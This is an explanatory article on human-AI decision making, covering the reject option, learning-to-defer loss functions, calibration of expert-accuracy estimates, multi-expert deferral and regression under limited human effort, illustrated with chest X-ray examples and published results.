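# Dividing decisions between humans and AI, or deciding together: learning to defer and its limits

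## Three ways for a person and a model to work on the same task

Human-AI decision making is the study of arrangements in which a person and a machine-learning model work on the same stream of decisions. Judges see computed risk scores before they rule on bail, lenders screen applicants with credit-scoring models, and hospitals run software over medical images that a doctor also reads. People usually hope that the pair will do better than either would alone. A model can draw on far more past examples than a person could read, while a doctor who has treated a patient for years knows things that no database holds. But Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, describe the empirical results as mixed and note that studies rarely explain where the improvement is supposed to come from.

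A hospital can give each decision to either a person or a model, whichever seems better suited to it, or it can have both contribute to the same decision. A large technical literature studies the first approach.

### One X-ray and a few terms

Suppose a radiologist and a classifier both read chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. Each X-ray is a *case*, an input that needs a decision. The correct answer for a case is its *label*, here either "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The *classifier* is a model trained on past X-rays with known labels to predict the label of a new one. The radiologist is the *expert*, which in this field means the human decision maker, who may be wrong.

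The simplest way to score the person or the model is the *0-1 loss*, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Eighty mistakes on 1,000 X-rays give an average loss of 0.08, which is the error rate. The measure is crude, since it treats a missed pneumonia and a false alarm as equally bad, but much of the theory uses it because it keeps comparisons simple.

Most classifiers output a probability for each label. If a classifier gives an X-ray a probability of 0.7 for pneumonia and 0.3 for no pneumonia, its answer is "pneumonia" and its *confidence*, the probability of the most likely label, is 0.7.

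That number is only useful if it matches what happens. A classifier is *calibrated* if, among 100 X-rays to which it gives a 0.7 probability of pneumonia, about 70 patients have the disease. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a way of grouping the cases, and what it guarantees depends on the grouping. If 10% of a hospital's X-rays show pneumonia, a classifier that outputs 0.1 for every patient is perfectly calibrated when all the X-rays form a single group, but it does not help distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. If every distinct image is its own group, a calibrated classifier gives the true probability of pneumonia for each image, and no predictor working from the image alone could do better. Machine-learning work usually falls between these extremes and groups cases by the classifier's confidence.

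### The reject option

An early way to involve a person was to let the model decline to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes such a model as a predictor, which produces an answer, joined to a rejector, which either releases that answer or returns nothing. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out an optimal rule for rejection and the general relation between errors and rejections.

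To derive the rule, suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention carries a fixed penalty λ, say 0.2. If the classifier's confidence p is accurate, its answer will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the average penalty for answering is 1 − p. Abstaining has the lower penalty when 1 − p is greater than λ, or equivalently when p is below 1 − λ. With λ at 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, so the classifier abstains on the X-ray at 0.7 and answers on one at 0.95. No other rule rejects fewer cases for a given error rate.

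All of this depends on p being accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. For example, if a classifier outputs 0.9 on a group of X-rays but is right on only 70% of them, they all clear the 0.8 threshold when they should have gone back to a person.

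A strict enough threshold also removes every error, because the model then answers no cases. Researchers therefore report *coverage*, the share of cases that the model answers without human input. If it answers 800 of 1,000 X-rays, its coverage is 0.8. The cost λ is often hard to quantify. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of hybrid decision systems, describes an equivalent formulation without λ, in which the designer fixes a minimum coverage and looks for the lowest error rate on the cases the model answers.

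Low confidence is only one reason to abstain. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish *ambiguity*, where the model cannot capture the correct relation between input and label, from *novelty*, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. A faint shadow that could be pneumonia or fluid is ambiguous, and more training images will not help if the X-ray lacks the information needed to tell the two apart. A child's X-ray is novel to a classifier trained on adults. Chow's rule is designed for ambiguity, while novelty usually requires a separate check of how much the new image differs from the training images, because a model can be confident and wrong on unfamiliar input.

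The reject option has a larger flaw, however, because it takes no account of the person who receives the case. The cost λ is the same whether the case goes to a specialist or a tired trainee. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a skin-cancer model that is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma and therefore passes such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should have answered despite its low confidence.

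Suppose a classifier reads two chest X-rays, each with a confidence of 0.7. The radiologist is right on 95% of images like the first but only 60% of images like the second. Chow's rule hands over both, for an expected 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 errors. Handing over the first and leaving the second with the classifier would reduce this to 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35. The rule can also make the opposite mistake, leaving an X-ray with the classifier at a confidence of 0.85 when the radiologist would almost never misread it.

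Madras and colleagues proved that the reject option is a special case of *learning to defer*, a more general method that takes account of where the human tends to be right and wrong. The reject option assumes that the human has the same loss on every input. This is unlikely to be true of real experts, and Punzi and colleagues point out that the cases a model rejects as difficult may well be difficult for the human too. They add that nobody has thoroughly investigated how much the reject option helps when a person has to take over.

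### Assistance, combination and delegation

Nalisnick and colleagues say that the vast majority of human-AI teams derive from three basic workflows. The X-ray at 0.7 can go through each of them.

In *assistance*, the human decides after seeing the model's output. The radiologist sees "pneumonia, 0.7" next to the image, weighs this against her own reading and what the patient has told her, and signs the report. Nalisnick and colleagues call this by far the most popular workflow, and they also count talking a problem through with a chatbot as assistance. The radiologist chooses how much weight to give the model's prediction, so she may ignore a correct one or follow a wrong one.

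In *combination*, a rule makes the final decision instead of the radiologist. She reads the image and puts the chance of pneumonia at 0.2. Averaging this with the model's 0.7 gives 0.45, which is below one half, so the team's answer is "no pneumonia". Practical rules are usually more elaborate than an average, and they often have to work with a *hard label*, such as "no pneumonia" with no probability or reasons. One astronomy project, for example, identified supernovae by merging volunteers' classifications with those of a neural network.

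In *delegation*, only one party answers. A *deferral policy*, also called a rejector, assigns the X-ray to the classifier or to the radiologist, typically by comparing the classifier's confidence with an estimate of how often the radiologist is right on such images. If that estimate is 0.9, she reads the X-ray unaided and the classifier's 0.7 has no further effect. If the estimate is 0.6, the hospital records the classifier's answer, "pneumonia", and she never opens the image. Delegation is appealing because it saves labour, whereas assistance and combination, as described here, need a person on every case. Online platforms commonly work this way, with a model catching the plainly prohibited posts and moderators ruling on the ambiguous ones.

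Nalisnick and colleagues credit their three workflows to the survey by Punzi and colleagues, but that survey uses the headings human oversight, learning to abstain and learning together. Learning to abstain corresponds to delegation. Human oversight, in which a person accepts or overrules the model's prediction, is close to assistance. Learning together is a continuing exchange in which the person may also correct the model. The survey has no separate heading for merging two finished answers by formula.

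### Better as a team, or better on one case

A team shows *complementarity* if it performs better across all cases than either the human or the model alone. Delegation can achieve this. Suppose the classifier is better on routine X-rays, the radiologist is better on X-rays of patients who have had chest surgery, and the 1,000 X-rays are split evenly between the two kinds. The table gives the number of correct answers.

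| | Classifier alone | Radiologist alone | Each kind to the stronger party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 routine X-rays | 475 | 425 | 475 |
| 500 X-rays after surgery | 350 | 450 | 450 |
| All 1,000 | 825 | 875 | 925 |

The team beats its better member by 50 cases, and yet on no single X-ray did the two parties pool what they knew.

*Synergy* here means combining both contributions to improve the decision on an individual case. Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, so the initial odds are 1 to 9. The classifier detects a texture in the image that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. This raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31, so the classifier still answers "no pneumonia". The radiologist misses the texture but learns of a symptom that is also four times as common with the disease. She reaches the same probability and also answers "no pneumonia".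 If the two clues are independent given whether the patient has pneumonia, together they raise the odds to 16 to 9, a probability of 0.64, and the combined answer is "pneumonia". A deferral policy would still answer "no pneumonia", because it can only choose between the two individual answers.

Usage varies. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) seems to treat complementarity and synergy as the same thing, since its full title also refers to evidence for "Human-AI Synergy". Rastogi and colleagues separate the two ideas but call them *across-instance* and *within-instance* complementarity. They write the team's answer on each case as a weighted average of the human's and the model's answers, with weights that add up to 1 and may differ from case to case. Delegation sets every weight to 0 or 1, while combination uses values in between. Across-instance complementarity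 is the variance of the human's weight over all the cases, and within-instance complementarity is 1 minus the average squared difference between the two weights.

If the radiologist decides two of four X-rays and the classifier decides the other two, the across-instance figure is 0.25 and the within-instance figure is 0. If the radiologist instead has a weight of 0.3 on all four and the classifier 0.7, the across-instance figure is 0 and the within-instance figure is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Both figures describe only how influence is spread. Two parties guessing at random with equal weights would have a within-instance figure of 1, the maximum, so a gain in accuracy has to be shown separately.

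The word "joint" causes a similar confusion. *Joint training* means fitting the classifier and the deferral policy together, whereas a staged method fits the classifier first and then adds the policy. In a *joint decision*, the human and the model both contribute information to the decision on a single case. Either can occur without the other. Madras and colleagues call their system a "joint decision-making framework", but its output on each case is either the model's prediction or the human's. A radiologist who consults an off-the-shelf classifier makes a joint decision without joint training.

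Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To Guide Human Decision Makers With Vision-Language Models*, criticise delegation as a *separation of responsibilities*, in which one party alone decides each case. How much is lost this way probably depends on what the two parties can see. Rastogi and colleagues ran a simulation in which two linear models, one standing in for the human, predicted a quantity that depended on ten features. When the models shared no features, the best weights tended to draw on both models for the same case. When they shared eight of the ten, the best weights moved towards handing each case to one model or the other. The simulation involved no people and used the best available weights, so it shows what a team could gain but not whether a real team would gain it. Still, it suggests that delegation loses least when both parties have much the same information.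 A radiologist who has spoken to the patient knows things that a classifier with only the image does not, so the practical question for such pairs is when assistance or combination could gain something that delegation loses.

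## Learning to defer: the assignment rule and how it is trained

Madras and colleagues replaced the reject option's fixed penalty λ with the expert's actual loss on the case. Deferring an image to a radiologist then incurs no loss if she reads it correctly, and the same loss as a classifier error if she misreads it. A designer who wants to save her time can still add a fixed penalty for each deferral.

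### Three simulated experts

Madras and colleagues tried this on two datasets. The task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend in COMPAS, a set of criminal records, and whether a patient had other serious illnesses, as measured by the Charlson Index, in Heritage Health, a set of insurance records. Real human decisions were hard to obtain, so they trained a second classifier to act as the expert and gave it information that the model lacked. On the health data, this was the patient's main condition, and the expert's error rate was 16%, against 21% for the model. On COMPAS, it was whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, and the expert's error rate was 24%, against 29% for the model. The extra information on COMPAS was generous, because anyone who reoffended violently has reoffended, so the simulated expert was given the answer for some of the defendants.

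Madras and colleagues built three versions of this expert. The first was accurate but not trained to be fair. The second was biased, with error rates that differed sharply between groups (black and other defendants, or patients over and under 70). The third was inconsistent. They flipped its answers with 30% probability for one subgroup (younger defendants in one dataset, men in the other), which made it less accurate overall than the model.

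The advantage of learning to defer was clearest with the inconsistent expert. At every deferral rate, the system that had learned to defer was more accurate than one using the reject option. The best versions also beat both the expert and a stand-alone classifier, even though the expert was the weaker of the two. They sent the expert more cases from the subgroup it handled reliably and fewer from the other. This only works if the deferral policy uses information about the case itself. A policy based only on the classifier's score cannot distinguish a young defendant from an old one, so Madras and colleagues had to drop their simpler, score-only version for this experiment.

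With the biased expert, the system deferred at different rates for the two groups, which offset part of the bias. It reached a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the reject option when paired with the accurate expert, with most of the benefit in fairness. These results show that the method can find and use a pattern in an expert's mistakes when there is one, but not whether real judges and doctors err in patterns this regular.

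### The deferral loss and the rule that minimises it

Madras and colleagues worked with two possible labels. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, extended the method to any number of labels and gave the loss the form that most later work uses. Let x be what the classifier sees, y the correct label, h(x) the classifier's answer and m the expert's answer. The deferral policy r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if it stays with the classifier. The loss on one case is

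1[h(x) ≠ y] · 1[r(x) = 0] + 1[m ≠ y] · 1[r(x) = 1]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. One of the two terms always vanishes, because only one party answers. Averaged over all cases, the loss is simply the team's error rate.

The best rule follows from looking at one x at a time. If the classifier answers, the best it can do is to give the most probable label, and it is then wrong with probability 1 minus the probability of that label. If the expert answers, the chance of an error is 1 minus the probability that the expert is right on such an x. The team should take whichever is smaller. So the policy should defer when the expert's probability of being right on x exceeds the model's highest class probability. (In a tie, either choice is equally good.)

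Chow's rule compares the same class probability with a constant, 1 − λ. Learning to defer replaces that constant with the expert's accuracy on x.

Suppose a hospital receives two equally common kinds of X-ray. The classifier is right on 95% of the first kind and 60% of the second, and its probabilities are accurate. The radiologist is right on 85% of both.

| | Classifier alone | Radiologist alone | Optimal deferral |
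|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 95% | 85% | 95% (classifier) |
| Second kind | 60% | 85% | 85% (radiologist) |
| All X-rays | 77.5% | 85% | 90% |

The team is five points more accurate than its better member, while the radiologist reads half the images. Chow's rule with λ at 0.15 would do just as well here, because she is equally accurate on both kinds of image. The newer method does better when her accuracy varies. Mozannar and Sontag found the same pattern in an experiment on chest X-rays with simulated experts. When the expert was right 70% of the time on every image, modelling the expert had no advantage over a threshold on the classifier's confidence, but it had a clear advantage otherwise.

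The 90% also depends on telling the two kinds of X-ray apart. If the policy sends a share e of each kind to the wrong party, accuracy falls to 95 − 10e on the first kind and 85 − 25e on the second, for an average of 90 − 17.5e. Once e passes about 0.29, the hospital would get better accuracy by giving every image to the radiologist. Nalisnick and colleagues argue that deferral policies in general need calibration fine enough to identify where each party is better.

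A fee for the expert's time shifts the comparison. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the cost of deferring as α times the expert's error plus a constant β. With α at 1, the radiologist must beat the classifier by at least β. Her lead on the second kind of X-ray is 25 points, so at a β of 0.3 she would never see one. (A cap on her total workload is a different matter, since it ties the decision on one X-ray to all the others.)

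### Each party has to be better somewhere

If the radiologist in the example were right on 96% of both kinds, the optimal policy would send her every case, and the team would score 96%, the same as she scores alone. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) generalizes this result. It divides cases into kinds, with a fixed loss for each party on each kind, and assumes that the team's loss on a kind always lies between those of its two members. If the classifier is at least as good as the human on every kind, the team then can't do better than the classifier on any kind, or on average. Complementarity therefore requires some kinds of cases where the human is better and some where the classifier is.

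Delegation always satisfies the assumption, because each answer comes from one party or the other. Pooling evidence can violate it, as in the earlier example of the two independent clues, where the combined answer was right even though both individual answers were wrong.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. In one of Donahue and colleagues' examples, the human has an average loss of 0.75 and the algorithm 0.5, and each is better on one of two equally common kinds of case. The pair still has a loss of 0.79, worse than either alone, because the human mostly ignores the algorithm on the cases where the algorithm is better and mostly follows it on the others. Picking the better party for each kind of case would have reduced the loss to 0.425. A deferral policy tries to automate this rule, which Donahue and colleagues regard as the best possible under their assumptions, though probably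 not a realistic description of how people use advice.

They also conclude that complementarity is easier to reach when losses vary a lot, so that a party is very good on some inputs and very bad on others. A hospital whose radiologist and classifier both do moderately well on everything has little to gain from dividing the work between them.

### A loss that training can use

The optimal rule depends on the class probabilities and the expert's chance of being right, neither of which is known in advance. A system has to learn both from past cases that record the input x, the correct label, and the expert's answer.

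Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The deferral loss provides no such direction because small adjustments usually leave it unchanged. If an adjustment raises the probability of the correct label from 0.40 to 0.41 but the classifier's answer is still wrong, the loss is still 1. The loss changes only in jumps, when the classifier's answer changes or r(x) switches between 0 and 1. Training therefore needs a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity whose minimum leads to the same decisions.

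Madras and colleagues made the policy output a probability of deferring and weighted the two parties' losses by it. Mozannar and Sontag treated deferral as one more label. For pneumonia, their network has three outputs, "pneumonia", "no pneumonia" and "defer". A softmax, the standard function for turning scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, converts them to shares, and the system takes the action with the largest share. The surrogate loss on one case is

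−log(share of the correct label) − 1[m = y] · log(share of "defer")

Suppose the patient has pneumonia and the shares are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the radiologist got this X-ray wrong, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69, and training pushes up only "pneumonia". If she got it right, a second term of −log 0.3, or 1.20, is added to push up "defer" as well. Each term raises its own output at the expense of the other, so how often she is right on similar images determines which output ends up larger.

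Let a be the probability that the expert is right on x. Averaged over many cases with the same x, the loss is smallest when each label's share is its true probability divided by 1 + a and the share of "defer" is a/(1 + a). In the worked example, an X-ray of the second kind has class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and an a of 0.85. The ideal shares are 0.32, 0.22 and 0.46, so the system defers. For the first kind they are 0.51, 0.03 and 0.46, so the classifier answers. Because all the shares have the same denominator, comparing them is the same as comparing a with the highest class probability, which is the optimal rule.

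A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions gives the same decisions as minimising the deferral loss itself. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their loss is consistent and that an extension of Madras and colleagues' approach to several labels is not. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the system trained with the older loss never deferred. The classifier's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so the classifier always looked like the better choice.

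Consistency is a limited guarantee because it assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, and real systems have neither. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of patients and a classifier that can only draw a straight line. The expert makes no errors on the larger group. A classifier trained on all the patients fits neither group well, whereas the best team has a classifier that fits the smaller group and a policy that sends the larger one to the expert. Another guarantee, *realizable consistency*, covers such situations. It requires that if some classifier and policy of the permitted type together make no errors, minimising the surrogate leads to such a pair. The older loss has this guarantee, at least for linear models and neural networks, but it is hard to optimise. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledged that it was unclear which kind of consistency mattered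 more in practice.

In their simulation of the two-group problem, they added a weight, also called α, that reduces the classifier's share of the loss on cases where the expert is right. Their system beat a simple alternative by 6.39 percentage points on average when α was 0, but had no advantage when α was 1. The loss is provably consistent only when α is 1, so the gain came from a version without that guarantee.

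The simple alternative was to train a classifier in the usual way, train a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and compare the two confidences. This method is also consistent, but Mozannar and Sontag's loss seems to make better use of limited data because it trains one network instead of two. On CIFAR-10, with a simulated expert who was perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest, the single network was about one percentage point more accurate on average. With only 2,000 training images, the gap was much wider, at 70.12% against 62.33%.

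In another test, the expert's answers came from labels that crowd workers had given to the same kind of photograph. An average worker labeled 95.22% of the photographs correctly. The team reached 96.29% with the new loss and 95.09% with the comparison of confidences, which did no better than the worker alone. The extra accuracy took more human effort, because the system trained with the new loss left 48% of the images to the worker, compared with 21% for the other system.

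Mozannar and Sontag also used CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest radiographs. They simulated an expert who was more accurate on images showing support devices, since patients with such devices may have a medical history that a doctor would know. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the system ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. When the expert was always right on images with devices and right on 70% of the others, their best results exceeded those of the confidence comparison by 0.016 to 0.043, depending on the condition.

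Dividing cases between a classifier and an expert can also make the system less fair than either one alone. Mozannar and Sontag compared how often harmless tweets in African-American English and in other English were flagged as offensive. The gap between the two rates was 0.226 for the classifier alone, 0.03 for a simulated expert, and 0.449 when the tweets were divided between them by comparing confidences. The loss function they proposed did not significantly reduce this last gap.

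### When the estimate of the expert's accuracy exceeds 1

A hospital may want the system not only to assign an X-ray to the radiologist but also to estimate how likely she is to be right. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that Mozannar and Sontag's network estimates this probability poorly.

At the ideal solution, the share of "defer" is d = a / (1 + a), where a is the expert's accuracy, so a = d / (1 − d). A share of 0.46 gives the correct accuracy, 0.85. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so d should never exceed one half, but a softmax does not enforce this limit. If training pushes d to 0.6, the formula gives an accuracy of 1.5.

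The limit of one half is also a difficult target for a network. If an expert is always right and a classifier can only guess between two labels, the ideal shares are 0.25 for each label and 0.5 for "defer". A network would probably put nearly everything on "defer" instead. The decision would be the same, so the assignment can be correct even when the probability behind it is meaningless.

Verma and Nalisnick checked how often this happens on CIFAR-10, with an expert who was right on 75% of the images in five classes and 20% of the rest. The estimate exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images. Capping those values at 1 did not solve the problem, because the system then appeared certain of an expert who was often wrong. The expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, was 7.58%.

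Verma and Nalisnick fix this by replacing the single softmax with separate yes-or-no classifiers, an arrangement called *one-vs-all*. One predicts whether the label is "pneumonia", another whether it is "no pneumonia", and a third whether the expert will be right. Each passes its score through a sigmoid, a function whose output always lies between 0 and 1. The third classifier estimates the expert's accuracy directly, so there is no formula to invert. The system still takes the action with the highest score. Verma and Nalisnick proved that the new loss is also consistent.

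The calibration error fell to 3.01%. The next test used HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven categories, with a simulated expert that also received details such as the patient's age and was right 74% of the time. The Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions of the expert's errors was 26.72 for the softmax and 8.02 for one-vs-all. This distance measures how much one distribution has to move to match the other. One-vs-all did not reduce accuracy on skin lesions, galaxy images or hate speech.

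The drawback is that the label probabilities come from separate classifiers and need not add up to 1, so only the probability of the most likely label is usable. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) showed that this drawback is avoidable. The problem with earlier softmax methods came from losses that treat "defer" symmetrically with the labels, not from softmax itself. An asymmetric version of softmax gives valid estimates of the expert's accuracy and keeps proper probabilities for the labels.

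### Underfitting

*Post-hoc estimators for learning to defer to an expert* (Narasimhan and colleagues, 2022) showed that existing losses can also encourage the classifier itself to underfit when the penalty for deferring is high. An underfit classifier fails to learn patterns that the data would have supported.

This follows from the general form of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, which gives each action a weight equal to the largest penalty for any action minus that action's own penalty. Suppose a hospital charges a fee of 0.2 for using the expert, and the expert is wrong on some case. Deferring then has a penalty of 1.2, a wrong label has a penalty of 1 and the right label has none. The right label therefore has a weight of 1.2, but every wrong label has a weight of 0.2, so training rewards the network a little for each of them. The right label holds 86% of the total weight when there are two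 labels, but less than 6% when there are 100. Its weight is still the largest, so the loss stays consistent, but the right label will be much harder for a network to identify with limited data.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that this problem, which had seemed to come from fees, also arises without any fee when the system can choose among several experts. The ideal share of each label is its probability divided by the total of 1 and all the experts' accuracies. With one radiologist who is 85% accurate, a label with a probability of 0.95 has an ideal share of 0.51. With twenty such radiologists, the divisor is 18 and the share drops to 0.05.

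Adding experts increased the system's error in Liu and colleagues' experiments, although an optimal system would not do worse with more experts, because it can ignore the ones it does not need. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they simulated experts on different breeds of dog and raised their number from 4 to 20. The error rose from 42.74% to 48.00% with the softmax loss and from 45.77% to 66.56% with one-vs-all. Their remedy counts only one expert per training case, the one with the highest score among those who were right. With this change, the errors at 20 experts were 41.32% for softmax and 42.25% for one-vs-all. On MiceBone, a dataset with answers from real experts, going from two experts to eight raised the error from 15.17% to 16.72% with the original softmax loss but lowered it from 15.23% to 13.35% with the remedy.

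Within two months, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) pointed out a flaw in the remedy in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*. When two experts are both right, training raises the higher of their scores and lowers the other, so an early lead grows even though it may be due to chance. In a simulation with a rare specialist, the system never chose the specialist on cases that a second expert also got right. The asymmetric softmax had a separate problem, because its estimate of each expert still depends on the label scores. With 32 near-identical simulated experts on CIFAR-10, its classifier's accuracy fell to 68.0%, compared with 90.8% for a classifier trained alone.

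Montreuil and colleagues instead use an ordinary softmax for the labels and a separate sigmoid to estimate each expert's accuracy, and the system compares the results. With 32 experts, the team's accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 85.9% for Liu and colleagues' method. Montreuil and colleagues also proved a bound on the team's excess error, which is its error minus that of the best possible team. With a suitable weight on the experts, the excess error is at most 2√2 times the square root of the gap between the surrogate loss that training reaches and its minimum. The bound does not worsen as experts are added, but it is loose. To guarantee an excess error of at most one percentage point, training would have to come within about 0.0000125 of the minimum.

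This design largely gives up joint training, which earlier researchers had counted as a main attraction of learning to defer. No term in the classifier's part of the loss involves the experts, so they can affect what the classifier learns only through any layers the two parts share. With 32 experts, the classifier's accuracy was 90.8%, the same as when it was trained alone.

### Specialisation and its cost

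The attraction was that the classifier could specialise. If the radiologist will read all the X-rays of the second kind, a classifier of limited size can use all its capacity on the first. Madras and colleagues' loss encourages this by giving less weight to the classifier's errors on cases the policy is likely to defer. An error on a case deferred with probability 0.9 counts a tenth as much as it would if the case were never deferred.

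Suppose specialisation raises the classifier's accuracy on the first kind of X-ray from 95% to 97% and lowers it on the second from 60% to 50%, no better than a coin toss. With the radiologist still deciding the second kind at 85% accuracy, the team improves from 90% to 91%. But Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, object that such specialisation makes the classifier useless on the cases where a person might want its opinion.

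Their example is fraud detection, where a model processes thousands of purchases a day and analysts review perhaps 5% of them. The analysts weigh the model's score with what else they know about the purchase. If the model never properly learned the difficult purchases, its score would mislead them. The system also becomes brittle, because the model has to decide those purchases alone when the analysts are away. In the X-ray example, the general classifier on its own is right 77.5% of the time and the specialised one 73.5%.

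Leitão and colleagues direct this criticism at learning to defer as a whole, but its strength depends on the loss. In Mozannar and Sontag's version with α at 1, the term for the correct label applies to every case, including those the expert gets right, and the ideal classifier is the best one on all cases. The criticism is much stronger when α is below 1. The large gain in their two-group simulation came from such a setting, so the setting that best exploits specialisation also does the most damage to the classifier as an adviser.

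Two further objections concern the data. Learning to defer normally requires the expert's answer on every training case, but analysts hired to check the hardest 5% of purchases cannot label all the others. Mozannar and Sontag had proposed filling the gaps with a model that predicts where the expert would err. Leitão and colleagues reply that this fails if the reviewed cases differ systematically from the rest, as they do when a system already sends analysts the purchases with the least certain predictions. The correct label may also be missing, because a company that declines a purchase never finds out whether the purchase was fraudulent.

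### Keeping the classifier fixed

As a solution, Leitão and colleagues suggested training the classifier first and then a policy that takes the classifier as given. They noted that Madras and colleagues had mentioned a similar possibility in passing, without reporting results. Narasimhan and colleagues arrived at much the same design while addressing underfitting. Their method trains a deferral function on top of an already trained model, so that it defers when the model's probability of error exceeds the cost of using the expert.

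In the version of this two-stage approach set out in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), the first stage trains a predictor with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy, and the second learns which expert should take each input. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) proves bounds on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one for that predictor. The approach is also practical because retraining an existing model is often too expensive or too slow, as *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* (2024) explains.

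*Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that with a fixed classifier and one expert, the second stage reduces to ordinary binary classification under the 0-1 loss. The assignment affects the loss only when exactly one of the classifier and the expert is right, so the policy has to learn which one is right in those cases.

In the worked example, suppose there are 2,000 X-rays of each kind and the classifier and radiologist err independently within each kind. On the first kind, the classifier alone is right on 285 images and the radiologist alone on 85. On the second, the classifier alone is right on 180 and the radiologist alone on 680. The policy can therefore learn from 1,230 of the 4,000 X-rays, and most of these correctly favour the classifier for the first kind and the radiologist for the second. The other 2,770 don't help it learn who should answer.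 A hospital with few labelled cases may therefore have far fewer useful ones than it thinks.

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) also address the second stage in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*. They imagine reweighting the data in two ways, one that makes the cases the model handles well more common and one that does the same for the expert. The policy then depends on how common a case is under each weighting. One form of this approach gives Chow's rule, and another takes the expert's performance into account.

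A two-stage system cannot produce a classifier that adapts to the expert, which would reduce accuracy considerably in Mozannar and Sontag's straight-line example. The loss is probably smaller for a large network that can fit both groups at once, and Montreuil and colleagues' results suggest that letting the experts influence the classifier's training can do more harm than good. In return, the hospital has a classifier that still works when the radiologist is ill. The classifier can also provide a useful second opinion on the X-rays she reads, since it is right on 60% of the second kind instead of 50%, although a deferral policy cannot use that opinion once it has given her the case.

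## Deferral for numerical predictions and under a limit on human effort

Radiologists also estimate quantities, such as the width of a shadow on an X-ray. If the true width is 20 mm, an estimate of 40 mm is far worse than one of 21 mm, but the 0-1 loss is the same for both because both are wrong. Numerical prediction, or *regression*, therefore usually uses the squared error, which here is 400 for the 40 mm estimate and 1 for the 21 mm estimate. Much of the work on deferral in regression also sets a firm limit on how many cases the expert can take, so deferring one case can mean that another can't be deferred.

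### Dividing the cases and fitting the model together

De, Okati and colleagues (2019), in *Regression Under Human Assistance*, studied a *ridge regression*, which multiplies each feature of a case by a weight and adds up the results. Training looks for weights w that give small squared errors, with a penalty λ‖w‖² that discourages large weights. The system also knows the human's expected squared error c on every training case. It has to choose a set S of at most n cases for the human, and weights for the remaining cases, that minimise

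(sum of c over the cases in S) + (sum of (y − w·x)² + λ‖w‖² over all other cases)

For any given S, a standard formula gives the best weights. Choosing S is hard because changing it changes the weights, and therefore the model's errors on all the cases it keeps.

Suppose each of three X-rays has a single feature, with values 1, 2 and 3, and their correct severity scores are 1, 2 and 9. The human is always right but has time for only one X-ray, and λ is 0.

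| X-ray given to the human | Best weight for the rest | Model's total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.29 | 12.9 |
| First | 2.38 | 11.1 |
| Second | 2.80 | 3.6 |
| Third | 1.00 | 0 |

When the model is fitted to all three X-rays, its largest error is on the second, because the third has raised the weight. If a hospital trained the model first and then deferred the X-ray with the largest error to a human, it would defer the second, although deferring the third would remove the error entirely.

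Trying every set is impractical for realistic numbers, since there are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 cases out of 100. De and colleagues proved that the problem is *NP-hard*, which means no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. Their proof uses a special case in which the human is always right, λ is 0 and up to n of the training labels are corrupted. The human should then take exactly the corrupted cases. Finding those cases is a problem called robust least squares, which earlier work had shown to be NP-hard.

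Some problems of this kind have a structure that lets a simple method do well. A function of a set is *submodular* if it has diminishing returns: adding an item to a set raises the function at least as much as adding the same item to a larger set that contains the first. The number of diseases a team of doctors can treat is submodular, because a new doctor brings fewer new skills to a big team than to a small one.

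De and colleagues showed that, with the best weights filled in, the logarithm of the total loss equals f(S) − g(S), where f and g are both submodular. Each is the log-determinant of a matrix built from the cases that stay with the model. The matrix for g uses their features, while the one for f also uses the correct answers and the human's errors. However, a difference of two submodular functions need not be submodular. Existing heuristics for such differences lower the loss at every step, but they are not guaranteed to end near the best solution.

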